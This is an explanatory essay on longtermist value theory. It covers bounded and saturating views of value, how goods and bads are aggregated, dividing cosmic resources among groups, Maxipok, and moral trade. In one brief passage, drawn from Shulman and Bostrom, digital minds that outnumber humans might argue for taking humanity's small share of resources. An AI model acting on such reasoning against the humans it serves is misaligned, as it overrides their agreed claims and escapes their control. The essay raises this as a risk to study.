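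Tarsney and Thomas raise a related objection to counting only the part of the universe that one's choices could affect. Suppose Ann and Bob are both average utilitarians who ignore everyone outside their own future. Ann first creates either one person with wellbeing 0, who will be gone before Bob's choice takes effect, or one with wellbeing −1, who will still be there. Bob then creates either three people at 5 or one at 6. If Ann chose the person at 0, Bob counts only the people he creates, so he prefers the single person at 6. If she chose the person at −1, he prefers three people at 5 because they raise the average more. Ann foresees this and creates the person at −1, since that gives her an average of 3.5 instead of 3. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5, but they don't get that outcome even though they have the same values and the same information.

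For anyone who still accepts a low ceiling on what humanity adds, the verdict depends on what happens to the bads. Separate aggregation means adding up all the goods and applying the curve to them, doing the same for all the bads, and subtracting the second result from the first. Joint aggregation means subtracting the bads from the goods and applying the curve to what remains. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of goods and 1 of bads with a future that has 5 units of goods and no bads. With f(x) = x/(1 + x) for goods and its mirror image for bads, the results are:

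| Future | Separate aggregation | Joint aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 goods, 1 bad | f(10) − f(1) = 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 | f(10 − 1) = f(9) = 0.90 |
| 5 goods, no bads | f(5) = 0.83 | f(5) = 0.83 |

The two methods rank the futures in opposite orders. If the curve is concave and starts at 0, f(g) is never more than f(g − b) + f(b). So when goods (g) exceed bads (b) and people treat goods and bads symmetrically, joint aggregation gives a value at least as high as the other method does.

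Separate aggregation makes tiny amounts of bads decisive. Suppose that common-sense utopia, around one star, is halfway to the ceiling on goods. By symmetry, one star system full of bads is halfway to the floor. If a civilisation spread over all 10²² stars is perfect except for one such system, its goods are worth almost 1 and its bads subtract 0.5, so it falls just short of a mostly-great future. As a share of the world's wealth, which MacAskill puts at $400 trillion, one part in 10²² is about four millionths of a cent. If bads could count for ten times as much as goods, a twentieth of a star system would be enough to prevent a mostly-great future.

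Such a view is fussy only about very large futures. If one part in a million of a civilisation is bad, its value on the same curve rises to 0.998 at about a thousand star systems, then falls almost to 0 as the civilisation spreads across the galaxies. A small, decent society would already be near the maximum value, and could stay there by not expanding. Calling separate aggregation fussy therefore assumes that most surviving civilisations would grow huge. Many people expect this, but it is a separate empirical claim.

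Raising the ceiling doesn't solve the problem. For a galaxy-spanning civilisation to tolerate one part in a million of bads, the point at which value reaches half the ceiling must move from one star system to about 10¹⁶ of them. Common-sense utopia is then worth about 10⁻¹⁶ of the maximum, so the view no longer supports the judgement that made a low ceiling attractive.

On joint aggregation, by contrast, flaws hardly matter. If 49% of a civilisation's 10²² star systems were hells and the rest were paradises that exactly offset them one for one, the surplus would be 2 × 10²⁰ star systems, and the future would be worth almost exactly 1. That makes the view easygoing, but it also means that a tiny change can greatly alter the future's value. If a million galaxies of bads exactly cancelled some larger number of galaxies of goods, the total would be 0, as good as extinction. Adding common-sense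 utopia around a single star would raise the value to 0.5 or more, while adding one star system of bads instead would lower it to −0.5 or less. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that such a small change could matter so much, and it does seem strange.

Putting a floor on how bad things can get causes problems whether goods and bads are aggregated separately or jointly. In a world with a million units of bads, nearly all the possible damage is already done. On separate aggregation, adding a trillion more would make things only about a millionth worse, so it would be worth doing for a tiny good. On joint aggregation, it would be worth taking a 50–50 gamble between adding a trillion more bads and cancelling the existing million. With no floor, or a very low one, a small chance of disaster outweighs a large chance of utopia. If the worst feasible future is worth −10,000, extinction is better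 than a gamble with a 1-in-10,000 chance of that future and the best feasible future otherwise. So a view that is easy to satisfy because it caps the value of goods can still favour extinction.

### The Saturation View

In April 2026 MacAskill proposed a theory, developed with Christian Tarsney, in which the ceiling on value comes from variety. Forethought published his first draft of it as *The Saturation View* (2026). It starts from the idea that a universe filled with copies of the single best life seems worse than one with the same number of excellent but very different lives. Most theories of population ethics imply the opposite, because the copies have more total wellbeing and perfect equality.

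MacAskill pictures the possible kinds of experience as points on a colour wheel, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its point and the area around it, and experiences with more wellbeing shine more brightly. The brightness at any point has a maximum, and each further experience of nearly the same kind adds less. The value of a world is the total light from good experiences minus the total light from bad ones, which is counted on a separate wheel.

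His toy version has nine cells, and a cell with x units of wellbeing has a brightness of x/(x + 1). An experience at the edge of the grid spreads its wellbeing evenly over up to six cells. If copies of one experience that covers six cells produce 18 units of wellbeing, each of those cells gets 3 units and a brightness of 0.75, for a total value of 4.5. Doubling the number of copies raises the total only to about 5.1, and no number of copies can bring it to 6. With enough wellbeing, the value of a world with varied experiences can get arbitrarily close to 9.

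Because value has a maximum and a minimum, the view isn't fanatical, and the 50,000 trades stop once the only way to multiply wellbeing by ten is to add more of what already exists in abundance. MacAskill also thinks the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of barely worthwhile lives is better than any given population of superb ones, but for this he has to assume that barely good experiences can light up only a limited part of the wheel.

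This view is bounded, but MacAskill's preferred version is almost linear over a very wide range. He suggests that each experience lights only a tiny area, and that brightness increases almost in proportion to wellbeing until there are vast numbers of near-copies. One of his curves is still linear to within one part in 10,000 halfway to the maximum. Common-sense utopia would light only a few specks of the wheel, so it would be worth almost 0, as it would be on a linear view.

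It is unclear whether the ceiling would ever matter. MacAskill imagines that getting near the maximum might take trillions of trillions of kinds of experience, and elsewhere that getting halfway with one kind might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies. On the lowest reading of both figures, humanity would need about 10⁶⁰ experiences. Tarsney and Thomas cite an estimate that an interstellar civilisation could support 10⁵⁴ years of human-like experience, or 3 × 10⁶¹ seconds. That is more than enough if each experience lasts a second, but not if each lasts a minute. MacAskill meant both figures as illustrations, so the calculation shows only that either outcome is possible.

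On a linear view, the best future repeats one ideal arrangement. If variety adds value, it does not, which removes part of the case for a narrow target. Groups that pursue quite different kinds of good life would together achieve more of that variety than any one of them could alone, provided that their lives really are good. But a near-best future would still need enormous scale and variety, and few societies would achieve both without trying.

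Aliens are a problem here too, because in an infinite universe other civilisations may already have achieved all the value possible. MacAskill admits that we may well live in such a world. Extinction and the best feasible future would then be equally good, so a scale that sets them at 0 and 1 would make no sense. He leans towards solving this with infinitesimal numbers, which are larger than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. An additional good life would then still add some value, however little.

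MacAskill regards suffering as the strongest argument against his view. If bad experiences also saturate, then in a world that already contains enough torture, adding any amount of similar torture plus one barely good life can be better than adding nothing. He replies that every bounded view combined with expected value has comparable results. Letting suffering add up without limit would bring back fanaticism. A billion galaxies of misery could then be better than near-certain bliss with a tiny chance of enormous numbers of lives just below the neutral point.

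On the Effective Altruism Forum, where MacAskill (2026) posted a summary also titled *The Saturation View*, Tobias Häberli argued that torture is no less bad for its victim because similar torture has happened elsewhere, and that we probably can't find out whether it has happened on distant planets. He added that the theory can't be excused because its bad results need huge numbers, since the Repugnant Conclusion needs them too. A reader of Forethought's newsletter gave a harsher example. If the relevant kinds of bliss and torment are already saturated, it could be good to send infinitely many people from eternal bliss to eternal torment so that one person can enjoy a sweet. The infinitesimal repair doesn't seem to help, because the sweet adds an ordinary amount of value and the torment adds only an infinitesimal amount of disvalue.

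Other replies questioned the basic assumptions. Paolo Lammens argued that people prefer variety because boredom lowers wellbeing, which the thought experiment already accounts for by fixing everyone's wellbeing. He also called the assumption about barely good experiences ad hoc, because such lives might just as easily come in more varieties than superb ones. A commenter called JKM doubted that variety has value in itself, and would choose one unvarying torture over a mix of that torture and a slightly worse one. MacAskill has an answer to the boredom objection, since the first *David* seems more valuable than its thousandth replica, even though statues can't get bored. The charge of being ad hoc is harder to answer, because he accepts that one may choose the structure of the wheel partly to get plausible results.

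### The classification

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that an easygoing view is unlikely to be correct, because only joint aggregation with a low ceiling on humanity's contribution is clearly easygoing, and it has serious faults. But a view isn't improbable just because it is one category among several, and every other category has serious faults too. Fanaticism, for example, is as hard to accept as letting a single star tip the balance. Their conclusion is best supported for linear views, and for views that put a ceiling on the value of the whole universe if there are many other civilisations.

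| View | What a mostly-great future takes | Common-sense utopia | Verdict | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Most resources, put to nearly the best use | Almost 0 | Fussy | Fanaticism |
| Ceiling on the whole universe | The same, if other civilisations are numerous | Almost 0 | Fussy in a crowded universe, for most curves | Value depends on distant aliens |
| High ceiling on what humanity adds | The same | Almost 0 | Fussy | Little reason for a ceiling so high |
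| Low ceiling on what humanity adds, separate aggregation | Almost no bads | 0.5 or more | Fussy about vast futures, easygoing about small, clean ones | Stochastic dominance; a trace of bads is decisive |
| Low ceiling on what humanity adds, joint aggregation | More goods than bads, by a small margin | 0.5 or more | Easygoing | Stochastic dominance; tipping; may favour extinction |
| Saturation View | Great scale and great variety | Almost 0 | Probably fussy | Extra suffering can cost almost nothing |

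## How much value does each group get from its share of resources?

Suppose that groups divide the reachable resources and don't trade. Each uses its share as well as it can by its own standards, and none cares what the others do with theirs. How well a group does then depends on the size of its share, s, and on how much value, by its standards, a given amount of resources can produce. Three functions with convenient numbers give a sense of the range, but they are not estimates of anybody's values.

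- Linear: V(s) = s
- Square root: V(s) = √s
- Satiable: V(s) = 1.01s/(s + 0.01)

Each function equals 0 when a group has no resources and 1 when it has all of them. In the satiable function, the 0.01 means that a group gets about half of its maximum value from 1% of all resources, and the 1.01 makes the value exactly 1 when the group has everything.

| Share of resources | Linear | Square root | Satiable |
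|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 51% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 99% |

These figures measure the value each group gets, judged by that group's own view. If one group holds the correct view, its figure is also the value of the whole future according to that view.

A group needs more than 50% of resources for the future to be mostly-great by its own standards if its value function is linear, more than 25% if it is square-root, and just under 1% if it is satiable. With equal shares, three square-root groups could all reach their threshold, and so could 101 satiable groups. But N linear groups with equal shares get 1/N each, so none can reach it, even when there are only two and each gets exactly 50%.

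One linear group and many satiable ones can all do well if the linear group gets a larger share of resources. With five satiable groups, equal shares would give each satiable group 95% of its possible value and the linear group 17%. If each satiable group took 5% of the resources instead, it would still get 84% of its possible value, and the linear group would get 75%.

The split is far more lopsided in Forethought's example of a majority that keeps only the Milky Way. The utilitarians lose almost nothing by giving up one galaxy in twenty billion, but the majority does well only if it is very easy to satisfy. On the satiable function in the table, one galaxy would give the majority about five billionths of the possible value. To get 99% from one galaxy, it would have to be half satisfied with about a hundredth of a galaxy. The example also depends on there being only one linear group. If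 the utilitarians split into two equal camps that disagree about which experiences are best, each camp gets just under half of the possible value.

### Cheap claims

Philosophers had noticed before Forethought's series that some values take few resources to satisfy. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider a world where AI far more capable than people has made the economy vastly larger. If 5% of the world's output could pay everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year and also provide excellent healthcare and entertainment, the case for such an income would be stronger than it is today, when it would take a larger share of output and buy much less. They calculate that this requires a world economy of about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times its size in 2017, or roughly six doublings. Output per person doubled about every 35 years over the past century,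 so at that pace it would take some two hundred years. They expect growth to be much faster with advanced AI.

Their other examples have the same structure. If a state were so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life, it might hardly matter whether it gave 0.1%, 1% or 10%, as long as it gave something. A planner who cared a great deal about cheap meat and only slightly about animals would allow factory farming in a poor society and discourage it in a rich enough one. A planner who didn't care about animals at all would never discourage it, however rich the society became. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that when resources are very plentiful, how generous people are on average matters less than whether they are generous at all. They call the desired minimum "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny positive quantity.

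They give several reasons for wanting epsilon-magnanimity. Many people today would prefer such a future, especially those whose wishes currently go unmet for lack of resources. People who are unsure which moral claims are right can honour a great many of them with very few resources. And anyone who recognises even a weak duty of generosity has a reason to make sure it is met. Epsilon-magnanimity could come from a single dominant actor who is slightly generous, or from many actors with different values who each keep some influence. The second route is close to a fair pluralistic future, and it doesn't depend on one actor's character.

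The argument covers only values that need few resources and that nobody opposes except because of the resources they use. It excludes, for example, the wish that there be no cruelty to animals anywhere. Someone with this wish needs hardly any resources, but no share of the galaxies will satisfy them if other people are cruel to animals in theirs. Dividing resources therefore works much better for groups that want something to exist than for groups that want something not to exist.

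Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, put numbers on a split between humans and what they call super-beneficiaries, digital minds that get far more wellbeing out of resources than humans can. They compare three policies:

- All resources go to humans.
- All resources go to super-beneficiaries.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" considers a split that gives 99.99% of resources to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, this is about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. The paper suggests that, from an ordinary human perspective, it may also be more than 90% as desirable as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. If humanity could reach twenty billion galaxies, 0.01% of them would be two million. People who don't know which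 group would otherwise get everything therefore have good reason to give up some chance of each extreme for a better chance of the split.

The 90% figure is a judgement, not a measurement. It assumes a view far more satiable than the one in the table, on which 0.01% of resources gives only 1% of the value. A function of the same shape gives 90% of the value at 0.01% only if people are half satisfied with about 0.001% of all resources. That is plausible for someone who wants a good life for themselves, their family and their community, but much less plausible for someone who wants the galaxies to contain as much human life as possible.

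Shulman and Bostrom think such a split would be harder to preserve than to describe. Humans would live alongside minds that outnumber and outpace them, and those minds could make a moral case for taking the humans' 0.01%, since they would do more good with it. One suggestion is to create a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement. Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether it is acceptable to design minds so that they will consent.

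### Would very rich people still want more?

Most people's ordinary wishes look satiable. Whether the people themselves would be satiable once they owned galaxies is less clear. Economists call preferences quasilinear when the benefit from one kind of spending tapers off while the benefit from another stays constant. Forethought writes this as

U(x, y) = f(x) + y,

where x is what a person spends on themselves, y is what they spend altruistically, and f rises ever more slowly. The person does best by spending on themselves until one more dollar there adds no more than a dollar given away, and giving away everything beyond that.

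If a person's benefit from spending x million dollars on themselves is f(x) = 10 ln x, and each million they give away is worth 1 to them, they will keep the first $10 million and give away the rest, because the marginal benefit of self-interested spending, 10/x, falls to 1 when x is 10. Someone with $5 million gives nothing, someone with $20 million gives half, and someone with $10 billion gives 99.9%. If the person cared a hundredth as much about altruistic spending, they would start giving at $1 billion, and at $1 trillion they would again give away 99.9%. A weaker altruistic preference raises the wealth at which people start giving, but only someone with no such preference would never give. The optimistic version of the argument assumes that such people are rare.

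The argument is sound but incomplete. Forethought accepts that if people deliberately decide how to use the cosmos, most resources will go to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly. But those preferences may not be altruistic, as the wish to collect galaxies shows. Somebody could also want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others might want ever more shrines to themselves, knowing the shrines benefit nobody.

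Competition for status could also use up resources without limit. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, consider people who want to be richer than as many others as possible. For one such person, more money eventually stops helping, because nobody is left to overtake. But if many people want to be the richest, no amount of wealth satisfies all of them, and their combined demand never levels off. Ideology raises a different difficulty, because people might spend nearly everything on what they mistakenly believe is good, such as building endless temples to their favoured god.

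Evidence about how rich people behave today is limited. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about 6% of their income. It starts from a figure of $190 billion for giving in 2022 by people with more than $30 million, and assumes that billionaires gave about a quarter of it because they hold about a quarter of that group's wealth. Billionaires reinvest most of their income, so their giving is a larger share of what they spend, perhaps 20–50%. On those figures, they spend between $100 billion and $250 billion a year and reinvest at least $550 billion. How the reinvested money is eventually used matters far more than the 6%, and the figures don't show whether a billionaire is saving to give later or will never give.

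Forethought adds that richer people today don't seem to give a noticeably larger share, and within rich countries they may give a smaller one. This counts against the quasilinear argument, which predicts that the share rises with wealth. Even billionaires may still be below their turning points, but if so, the theory is hard to test on anyone alive.

Even if the quasilinear argument is right, it creates a problem for dividing resources, because someone with any linear preference may not be satiable. Suppose that a person's private wishes are worth 1 unit in total, that one galaxy is enough to fulfil them, and that each galaxy used for altruistic projects adds a millionth of a unit. Twenty billion galaxies would add 20,000 units, so by the person's own standards, having only one galaxy would be about 0.005% as good as having them all. If each galaxy added a trillionth of a unit instead, all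 of them together would add only 0.02 units, and having one galaxy would be about 98% as good as having them all. In both cases the person would use every spare galaxy for altruistic projects. We therefore can't infer how much rich people would mind losing their surplus from how they spend it.

### From one in N to ten in N

People with satiable views need few resources, so how much someone with a linear view can get depends mainly on how many other people have linear views. If the correct view is linear, its holders might start with an advantage, because few people today have preferences about the use of whole galaxies, and those who do are unusually altruistic. Great wealth would erode that advantage, because more people would turn their attention to whatever they can't get enough of. Forethought thinks reflection with the help of highly capable AI might also erode it.

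Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, then about 10 in N of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind have altruistic ones. If all the altruists have linear preferences, this implies that about one person in ten has linear preferences, since (1/N) ÷ (1/10) = 10/N. Forethought gives no data for the factor of ten.

Suppose that everyone starts with an equal share, and that the nine-tenths of people with satiable preferences end up keeping almost nothing, either because they exchange their galaxies for something else or because the rules of division give them only what they need. The altruists then control about 10/N of all resources. On a linear view, and with everything else worth nothing, half the value requires

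10/N ≥ 1/2, so N ≤ 20.

At least 5% of people must hold the correct view and act on it, and more than 5% must do so for the future to count as mostly-great. Without any transfer from the satiable majority, that 5% would have only 5% of the value.

The result depends heavily on how many people have linear preferences. If half the population had them, the factor would fall from ten to two, and altruists would have to be 25% of the population to get half the resources. If only 1% had them, the factor would be a hundred, and altruists would need to be only 0.5% of the population. Altruists could also disagree among themselves. If the factor is ten and altruists are 5% of the population but split into four equal camps, the camp with the correct view gets an eighth of the resources.

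The smallest minority that Forethought considers is one person in a million. With the factor of ten, this group would hold one part in a hundred thousand of the resources, and on a linear view the future would be worth about 0.00001. The group could still do well if almost everyone else were satiable, or if some uses of resources served several values at once, but its own share would leave it far below half.

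### Futures that are neither worthless nor nearly ideal

Dividing resources allows a wide range of outcomes between a group getting everything and getting nothing. MacAskill and Assadi use this to argue against a common approach to the long-term future, Bostrom's rule of thumb Maxipok, which says to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The rule makes most sense if nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. In that case, the only thing worth doing is making the high-value futures more likely.

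The best case for Dichotomy on a linear view is a strong form of the fat-tail claim, on which some ideal use of resources, called "valorium", is more than a thousand times as valuable as other likely uses. But this leaves out civilisations that produce valorium with only some of their resources. If groups that produce valorium control 30% of the cosmos and everyone else's efforts are a thousandth as valuable, the future achieves 0.3007 of the possible value. If they control 3%, it achieves about 0.03. Individuals can also divide their own budgets between selfish projects, things that are really good and things they wrongly believe to be good, and these splits need not be close to all or nothing.

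They separate two ways of improving the future. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we do, with the subscript 0 for doing nothing and 1 for taking some action. The action's effect is

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

The first part is the gain from greater safety, and the second is the gain from a better future given safety. In one of their examples, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0% but make every later year 5% worse. If the future without it is worth 1, the added safety gains 0.01 and the lower quality loses 0.05, so the government does more harm than good even though it is the better choice under Maxipok.

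The same formula shows how much shares can matter. Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, as MacAskill estimates, and the correct view is linear and its supporters control 10% of all resources. Increasing their share to 12% would add 0.8 × 0.02, or 0.016, to expected value. Achieving the same gain through safety alone would require raising the chance of survival from 80% to 96%. This comparison doesn't show that anyone knows how to increase their share by two percentage points.

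The arithmetic so far has treated what other groups do as nearly worthless on the correct view. If their resources are on average a fraction e as valuable as the best use, the whole is worth

v = s + (1 − s)e.

The holders of the correct view need almost half of all resources for a mostly-great future if e is 0.001, but 29% if e is 0.3. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about whether the gap is a thousandfold. As evidence for a smaller gap, they cite the Weber–Fechner law, the finding that sensations such as brightness grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus. They also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, with ten neutral years otherwise. The guarantee seems better, or at least not clearly worse, which suggests that people don't think the best possible experience is a thousand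 times better than the best they know. But human imagination may be a poor guide, since evolution didn't shape people for wellbeing. Even a ratio of three would leave most uses below half the value of the best, so their agnosticism is compatible with MacAskill's earlier argument with Moorhouse.

If value has a low ceiling, any decent share of resources in good hands might bring the whole future close to that ceiling, so dividing resources would no longer produce intermediate values. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this holds only if the other groups don't create bads. If they do, and value has no floor, the future could lie anywhere from fairly good to almost as bad as possible.

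The division of resources has to last if it is to matter for billions of years. MacAskill and Assadi think it plausible that star systems are defence-dominant, meaning that a group could hold one against a much richer attacker. Attackers would have to hit targets light years away, while defenders could put up clouds of dust or credibly threaten to destroy the resources. This is a conjecture about technology nobody has built, and threatening to destroy the resources puts at risk the value being defended. Defence-dominance would also protect groups only from each other. A group that held its territory for a billion years could still lose the values that made its share worth having, unless AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, as MacAskill and Assadi suggest.

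Division could restore the two clusters if many groups settle space independently. Suppose each group has a 10% chance of using its territory ideally. With ten equal groups, the share of territory used ideally averages 10% with a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points, so futures vary a lot. With ten thousand groups, the standard deviation is 0.3 points. Nearly every surviving future would then be worth about 0.1, and extinction would again be the main thing to avoid. Division therefore doesn't have to spread futures out. But 0.1 is far below the best, and that value depends on the 10% chance, which people might influence before the groups set out. Groups descended from one civilisation are also unlikely to succeed or fail independently.

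Another possible reply is that if people in every territory want to do whatever is right, and they share evidence and arguments, their opinions about what is right should grow closer, and the territories would come to look alike. But the mathematical results behind this idea assume that people start with the same prior probabilities, and people with different moral starting points may not share them.

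Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so it can be useful even though it sometimes gives the wrong answer. Rival states could share the goal of avoiding extinction, whereas any attempt to enlarge one view's share of the cosmos gives people with other views a reason to resist. A reader of *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the essay, objected that nobody knows how to reduce existential risk, since the way to do it might be to slow AI development or to press on and solve its safety problems first. Nobody knows how to improve the division of resources either. If star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill and Assadi suppose, mistakes in the first allocation could be permanent unless the owners agree to trade.

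## How much can trade between groups with different values add?

Two owners of star systems will agree to trade if each prefers what the other is offering. In ordinary commerce, this happens because people have different tastes, skills or possessions. Ord (2015) argues in *Moral Trade* that moral disagreement can also make trade possible. Two people who disagree about what matters can each do something the other cares about, so that both think the world is better for it.

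His opening example concerns two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because of how farm animals suffer, and she gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Paul gives 10% of his income to such charities. He doesn't think animals matter morally, and he eats meat mostly because it is convenient. Neither persuades the other to change their moral views, but they agree that he will become a vegetarian and she will start giving 1% of her income to fight poverty. Either can end the deal at any time, and once a year each asks how the other is keeping up. Paul gives up a little convenience, and several hundred dollars a year go to people he wants to help. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

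People with directly opposed views can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. They both like Oxfam, so they send it the whole $2,000 instead. The deal can work even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other. Each would then value the two campaign donations together only as much as an unopposed $500 to their own side, so both gain if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign.

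Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, applies similar reasoning to a contest over the whole future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists would remove most wild habitats to end the suffering in them. Whichever side first controls an AI as capable as people will decide the outcome, and each has a 50% chance. If winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0, each side's expected value is 50. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. The ecologists might find this 60% as good as winning, in which case both sides would get 60 for certain.

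The extra ten points exist only because the ecologists care more about some animals than others. If they valued every animal equally, removing 60% of the animals would leave them with 40 points, and the two sides' scores would add up to 100 under any division. Some groups would lose by compromising. If a group's value rises with the square of its resources, half of all resources gives it a quarter of the maximum value, whereas a 50% chance of everything is worth half the maximum. Tomasik thinks such groups are rare.

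### What a trade needs

Victoria can't see what Paul eats for lunch, so she can't be sure he is keeping his side of the trade. Ord calls this a problem of factual trust. It is worse than in a shop because the deal continues for years and neither side can watch the other deliver. The two sides can check receipts, rely on wanting the deal to continue, or put money in escrow and forfeit it if they cheat. Trust is a particular difficulty for utilitarians, who are often the ambitious minority in these examples. Under most forms of consequentialism, they should break their side of the bargain if there is no enforcement and they have no reputation to protect.

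The harder problem is what Ord calls counterfactual trust. Victoria gains nothing if Paul was about to give up meat anyway, and Paul himself may not know whether he was. A trade therefore needs a baseline, an agreed view of what each side would do without it. Contract law can't supply one, and the baseline is harder to guess for longer deals. People can also manipulate it. Someone who is indifferent to animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord accepts that this could use up much of the benefit in some areas. He doesn't think it would make trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers that they believed made things worse.

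Markets for moral trade have been small. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped Ralph Nader's supporters in swing states exchange votes with supporters of Al Gore or John Kerry elsewhere, and a federal appeals court later ruled that such vote swapping was legal. In 2012 a site called Repledge offered to cancel out matching donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity, but its owner took it down before any trades happened, presumably because of unresolved legal questions.

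The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc tested whether people would want such deals in two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 election, reported in an early draft of *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025). Large majorities were open to redirecting donations from opposing sides to a neutral cause, even on abortion, although support was lower there than for party politics. The most common practical worry was that the other side wouldn't keep its word, followed by discomfort at treating principles as something to sell. People with stronger views were less willing to trade. This result matters most for the long-term future, because the people who care enough to bargain over galaxies may be the least inclined to do it. The experiments also measured only what respondents said they would do.

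### What people would still have to trade

Some reasons for trade would fade in a technologically advanced society. Investors often trade because they expect different things to happen, and Forethought suggests that they would disagree less if they all had superintelligent advice. Differences in skill would probably matter less too, if everyone could use the same technology. But groups could still differ in what they want:

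- Kinds of resources. Some people may want star systems with rocky planets to live on, and others may want to preserve the most beautiful regions of space.
- Places. One group may care especially about our own solar system, while another is indifferent to location.
- Time. A group that discounts the future at 2% a year values a galaxy it will receive in 500 years at about a twenty-thousandth of one it receives today. A patient group would gladly wait.
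- Risk. Nobody may be able to find out whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A cautious group would rather have one certain galaxy than three that each have a 60% chance of being empty, but to a group with a linear view those three are worth 1.8.

These differences help explain why linear views could come to direct most resources even if few people hold them at first. In its 2026 essay on moral public goods, Forethought expects people with diminishing returns to trade away most of what they own, partly because they would prefer safe resources near Earth to risky ones far away. But in each case, the large gains come from a difference in attitude. Two groups that are equally patient, don't mind risk and don't care about location can trade only the first item on the list.

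Forethought thinks superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable, so groups wouldn't need to trust each other. AI delegates could also search as long as necessary for deals that benefit everyone, using few resources compared with the gains. Unbreakable contracts would solve the problem of factual trust, which is whether each side will keep its promises, but groups still wouldn't know what the other side would have done without a deal. That should matter less when groups exchange territory, because a group that receives a galaxy the other side could have used knows what it is getting.

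Agreements would be harder to enforce over astronomical distances. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies 110 million light years across. A round of messages would take about 110 million years, so even a trillion years would allow only about 10,000 rounds, before accounting for the expansion of space. Delegates could send inspectors home with the new agreement, but a distant galaxy could destroy the inspectors. He therefore thinks a deal would be easiest to make before anyone sets out. The groups could assign regions, or agree on a single compromise design and send it everywhere, which would remove the incentive to settle more than one's share. Either deal works only if the settlers keep the same goals for billions of years, and Tomasik doubts that they would. Forethought also expects most of the bargaining to come before widespread settlement,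 when groups would be exchanging claims to places nobody has reached.

### When one good serves several ideals

Groups can also gain from hybrid goods, which are uses of resources that score highly on two or more value systems. For example, Forethought describes a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, which might suit hedonists and people who care mainly about wisdom.

Suppose two groups have equal resources and linear views, and neither sees any value in the other's ideal. Without trade, each gets 50% of its maximum. If they instead put everything into a hybrid good that gives each group a fraction h of its maximum, both gain only if h is more than one half. At h = 0.6, each group gets a fifth more than it would without trade, and at h = 0.99, almost twice as much.

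With N equal groups, each gets 1/N alone and h from a good that serves them all. The gain is therefore

h ÷ (1/N) = N × h,

which can't be more than N. Two groups can at best double what they get, and a hundredfold gain would require one good that is nearly ideal on a hundred value systems at once. Forethought wouldn't expect such a good to exist in most cases. Many groups can still benefit from a poor hybrid, because h only has to be greater than 1/N. If a hundred groups found a good that scored 5% on every view, each would have five times as much as before, but still only 5% of its maximum.

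A minority needs a much better hybrid to reach half of the value possible by its own values. Say a majority controls 90% of resources, a minority controls 10%, and the hybrid scores 0.8 by both groups' values. The majority won't put everything into the hybrid, because it can get 0.9 alone. It could accept a plan that puts half of all resources into its own ideal and half into the hybrid, which gives it 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, the same as it gets alone. The minority would then get 0.4, which is four times the 0.1 it would get alone but still less than half, even though it receives the whole gain from the trade.

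In general, a minority with a share s can reach half, without making the majority worse off, only if

h ≥ 1/(1 + 2s).

The hybrid must score at least 0.83 if the minority has 10% of resources, 0.98 if it has 1%, and 0.999998 if it has one part in a million. So if the majority also has a linear view, a small group with the correct view needs a hybrid that the majority considers almost perfect.

Forethought expects little gain from trade when both views are linear and each favours a very particular use of resources. For example, one group may want bliss and the other wisdom. A mind designed to produce the most bliss from a given amount of energy has no spare capacity for wisdom. Dividing its capacity equally between the two aims gives each group half of what it wants, as dividing the energy would. A mixed mind could even be worse than dividing the energy if either ideal loses most of its value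 when incomplete. How particular the ideals are depends on whether the best uses of resources are far better than all others, and the evidence for that is weak.

### Similar views can leave less to trade

Forethought describes Annie and Bob, who both think spiritual worship is very important but worship different gods, and Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob seem to have more in common with each other than with Claudia, but nobody can worship both gods at once, so any hour or building used to worship one god is lost to the other. Annie and Claudia could both benefit from a temple in a protected forest. Two utilitarians who disagree about which experience is best might be in the same position as Annie and Bob.

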